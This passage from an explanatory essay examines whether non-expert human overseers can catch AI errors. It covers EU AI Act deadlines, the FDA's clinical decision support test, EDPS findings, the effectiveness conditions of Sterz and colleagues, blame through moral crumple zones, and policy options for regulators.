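Suppose each of two reviewers wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only 4% of the false matches, but at least one will reject 19% of the true ones. If the second reviewer instead repeats half of the first one's wrong confirmations, perhaps because the photograph is blurred, both will confirm 10% of the false matches. How well the check works therefore depends on how much the reviewers' errors overlap, as it does when an overseer consults two AI models. The rule requires separate checks, but it does not require hiding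 the system's declared match from the reviewers.

The two-person rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. In these fields, a false match can lead to someone losing their liberty or their right to stay in a country.

### Which EU rules apply now

As of December 2026, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them the week before. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* explains that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

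| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 4, on AI literacy | 2 February 2025, in a weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Article 4 used to require organisations to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The EU's reason was that the original duty was a burden, particularly for small firms. The law firm White & Case notes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that businesses now face less risk if an individual employee falls short. If VDE's reading of Article 26 is right, this change may also have weakened the standard for overseers before that standard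 took effect.

The requirements may shrink further for some products. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where it will limit Article 14 and other provisions because product law already gives equal protection. It cannot limit Article 26 in this way, so deployers of those products will still need competent overseers. A type of system that is already on the market when the rules take effect can stay on sale without meeting them unless its design changes significantly.

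### The American test for medical software

The FDA uses the overseer's competence to help decide which software to regulate as a medical device. Under a 2016 law, some software that advises health professionals is not a medical device, so its maker does not need the FDA's permission to sell it. The software must meet four criteria: it must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces, it must work from medical information such as patient records and clinical guidelines, it must support a professional's decision, and it must let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

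The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), recommends that makers describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it relies on and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also point out missing or unusual information about the patient. In one acceptable example, a program lists treatments for kidney failure based on clinical guidelines, and the FDA expects the program's users to have "sufficient time and training" to understand those guidelines.

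If either is lacking, the software normally counts as a device. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble may be exempt from regulation, but one that predicts trouble in the next 24 hours will not be, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning. Software that gives recommendations to patients is also a device, even if it would be exempt when giving the same recommendations to doctors.

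This test treats competent review and regulation of the product as alternatives. The FDA leaves the decision to the professional if they can check the advice. If nobody can check it, the agency can require the maker to show that the software is safe and effective, as it did with the retinal screening system. The EU will require both a competent overseer and a system that meets technical standards.

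But the FDA's test concerns what the software is meant to allow, and doctors might not review its reasoning in practice. The FDA says only that makers may "in some cases" need to test this with users. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, some with recommendations from an AI system. When the recommendation was wrong and came with a simple, limited explanation, they chose significantly less accurately. The explanation was easy to understand but did not help them see the error.

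According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA has moved the limit on urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth, but still has not said exactly when a decision counts as urgent.

### Flawed assumptions about overseers

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) examines why oversight often fails and lists twelve flawed assumptions. Two concern the technology, including the belief that a system will hand over control when it meets an unusual case. Seven concern how people and systems interact, including the beliefs that overseers have real authority to overrule the system and that explanations improve their judgement. The other three are that overseers know what to do, are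 able to do the task, and intend to do it properly.

Overseers may not know what to do because nobody has told them when to intervene, or trained them to evaluate the system. The Basque Country, for example, introduced a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. Police officers and judges reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its scores, and some followed them without question. Better instructions can help, but an officer who knows the rules for overruling a score still has to recognise when a particular score is wrong.

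On the question of whether overseers can do the task, the EDPS quotes Bainbridge's argument that people cannot monitor a machine more capable than they are. But most of its discussion is about attention and time. Its example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. She could drive and would probably have recognised the danger if she had been looking. The EDPS recommends clear displays, prompt alerts and enough time to decide. These measures would have helped her more than they would help the loan officer, who may have plenty of time and still not know whether the 8% is right.

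The EDPS also warns against using overseers to make up for a poor system. IBM's Watson for Oncology sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments, and its makers relied on doctors to catch the errors. Many doctors did not have the time, or did not understand the system well enough, to challenge it confidently. Having a qualified reviewer can also encourage a company to test its product less thoroughly.

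### Can a non-expert meet the conditions for effective oversight?

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk. They argue that an overseer is effective only if four conditions hold:

- **Causal power:** the overseer can change what the system does, or what follows from it.
- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough about the situation, including the risk and how to reduce it.
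- **Self-control:** the overseer can choose an action and carry it out.
- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for the people affected.

A non-expert can meet three of these conditions. The pottery owner has causal power because the agent cannot file without her approval. Sterz and colleagues suggest that even the overseer of a system that ranks university applicants might have enough causal power if they can disregard the ranking and report problems to the maker. She also has self-control as long as she is awake, sober and not too bored to concentrate. Her intentions are probably good, though a mistake that lowers her tax bill might tempt her. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a manager who has to hire the best candidates and also make sure that the hiring system is fair.

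Epistemic access is much harder for her. She does not know that the German sales are in the wrong return, or that anything is at risk. Sterz and colleagues expect the overseer to know only enough to achieve the purpose of the oversight. A non-expert may therefore qualify where mistakes are obvious, or where a reliable test or a critic's evidence reveals them.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off their list of conditions because they see it as a means of meeting them. They count expertise in the AI's task among the factors that help, and doubt that someone without the necessary competence is likely to be effective. This seems better than requiring a professional licence or a course in AI literacy, because it allows for any source of the knowledge the overseer needs. But an organisation still has to find out whether the overseer has that knowledge. It can easily confirm causal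 power by pressing the stop button, but it can confirm epistemic access only by testing whether the overseer catches mistakes.

The AI Act covers the four conditions unevenly. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14 is specific about a stop button but vague about understanding the system's limits. It also does not mention understanding the system's input, which can matter as much as interpreting its output. The tax agent's output was easy to read, but the agent had never accounted for where the pots were stored.

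### Who is responsible for an error the overseer could not see?

Suppose a hospital assigns a nurse to oversee an AI system that recommends chemotherapy doses. She has the authority to reject any dose but no training in oncology. The system recommends a dangerous dose, she approves it, and the patient dies. Because her approval is on record, the hospital and the system's maker can both say she was responsible.

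The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of position a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, the person nearest to an automated system may take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots stalled the aircraft. The EDPS quotes her point that people are bad at jumping into an emergency at the last minute.

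Uber's safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors did not charge the company. Some of the blame was fair, because she could have watched the road. But the nurse could have paid full attention to every recommendation and still approved the dangerous dose.

The four conditions help explain why blaming her would be wrong. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. The nurse lacked epistemic access, so she was not responsible for failing to prevent this error. The hospital managers who appointed her may well be, since they knew that she had no training in oncology and could have chosen someone else. Sterz and colleagues caution that their definition is moral and that legal responsibility varies by place, so a court might still find the nurse liable.

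It is still useful to name an overseer who cannot judge every output, because patients need someone who can take their complaints, must explain what happened, and can halt the system while specialists investigate. A nurse can do this without knowing how to calculate a dose. If three patients fall ill after similar recommendations, she can see that something is wrong and stop the system. The AI Act's duties to suspend a risky system and keep its logs for at least six months support this role.

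Accountability may also make overseers more careful, but Sterz and colleagues note that it can have the opposite effect, since someone who has to file a report after every override may stop overriding. The overseer's power to stop the AI is also limited by what the overseer can see, so the nurse could act after the third patient fell ill but perhaps not before the first.

The hospital could therefore define her role by what she can do. She would be responsible for ignoring complaints, breaking the rules on when to call an oncologist, or leaving the system running after obvious harm. The hospital and the maker would be responsible for wrong doses that only a specialist could have recognised. This division matters more than her title, because a "human overseer" with no written limits could end up with all the blame.

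### Three policies

If a named overseer cannot judge the AI's work, policymakers have three main options. They can require an expert, restrict the AI to work that someone can check, or certify the system so that its safety does not depend on the overseer's judgement.

The American Medical Association's general position is to require an expert for medical decisions. This makes sense where experts are plentiful and still better than the AI at spotting the AI's mistakes. But the supply of experts then limits how many people the AI can help, and a strict rule would end retinal screening in clinics without an eye specialist. If, as Relins and Birks argue, the expert has to redo the work to check it, the AI also saves little time.

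Bainbridge's view that computers should use methods the person checking can follow supports restricting AI to checkable work. The FDA's test encourages makers to do this, because software that professionals can review may avoid regulation as a device. The restriction protects people against mistakes that nobody would notice, but it also rules out systems that work well for reasons nobody can follow. Its effect depends heavily on what counts as checking. AI could still write proofs that no human understands if a test or a proof checker is enough, but not if a person has to follow the reasoning. Organisations that want to use a system also have a reason to overestimate how well their staff can check it.

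**Certifying the system** puts the burden of proof on the maker. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing American healthcare providers are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. The groups argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the devices. This is probably true of testing, but providers would also benefit from passing on the liability.

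The FDA is still deciding how to regulate such devices. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on evaluating them before sale and monitoring them afterwards, and it received hundreds of comments. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports assessing risk by how independently a device acts and how harmful an error would be. Under that approach, a device that orders treatment on its own would face closer scrutiny than one that gives patients general information. The Chamber, whose members include device makers, also warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools.

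Certification takes time and money, partly because a substantial update may require repeating the trials. It also covers only the tasks the maker tested, so it suits an eye test better than a chatbot that people may ask about anything. The authority to certify is also in doubt. In the United States, states license doctors and the FDA regulates devices, and Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's power over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

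A regulator could use evidence about overseers to choose between these policies. Ben Green, cited by Sterz and colleagues, analysed 41 policy documents on human oversight and argued that governments should have evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them. To gather such evidence, a hospital could plant dangerous doses among the system's recommendations and count how many dangerous and how many safe doses the nurse rejects. If she missed most of the dangerous ones, the hospital would have to find an oncologist, limit the system to doses the hospital could check another way, or wait until the maker had shown that the system was safe without her.
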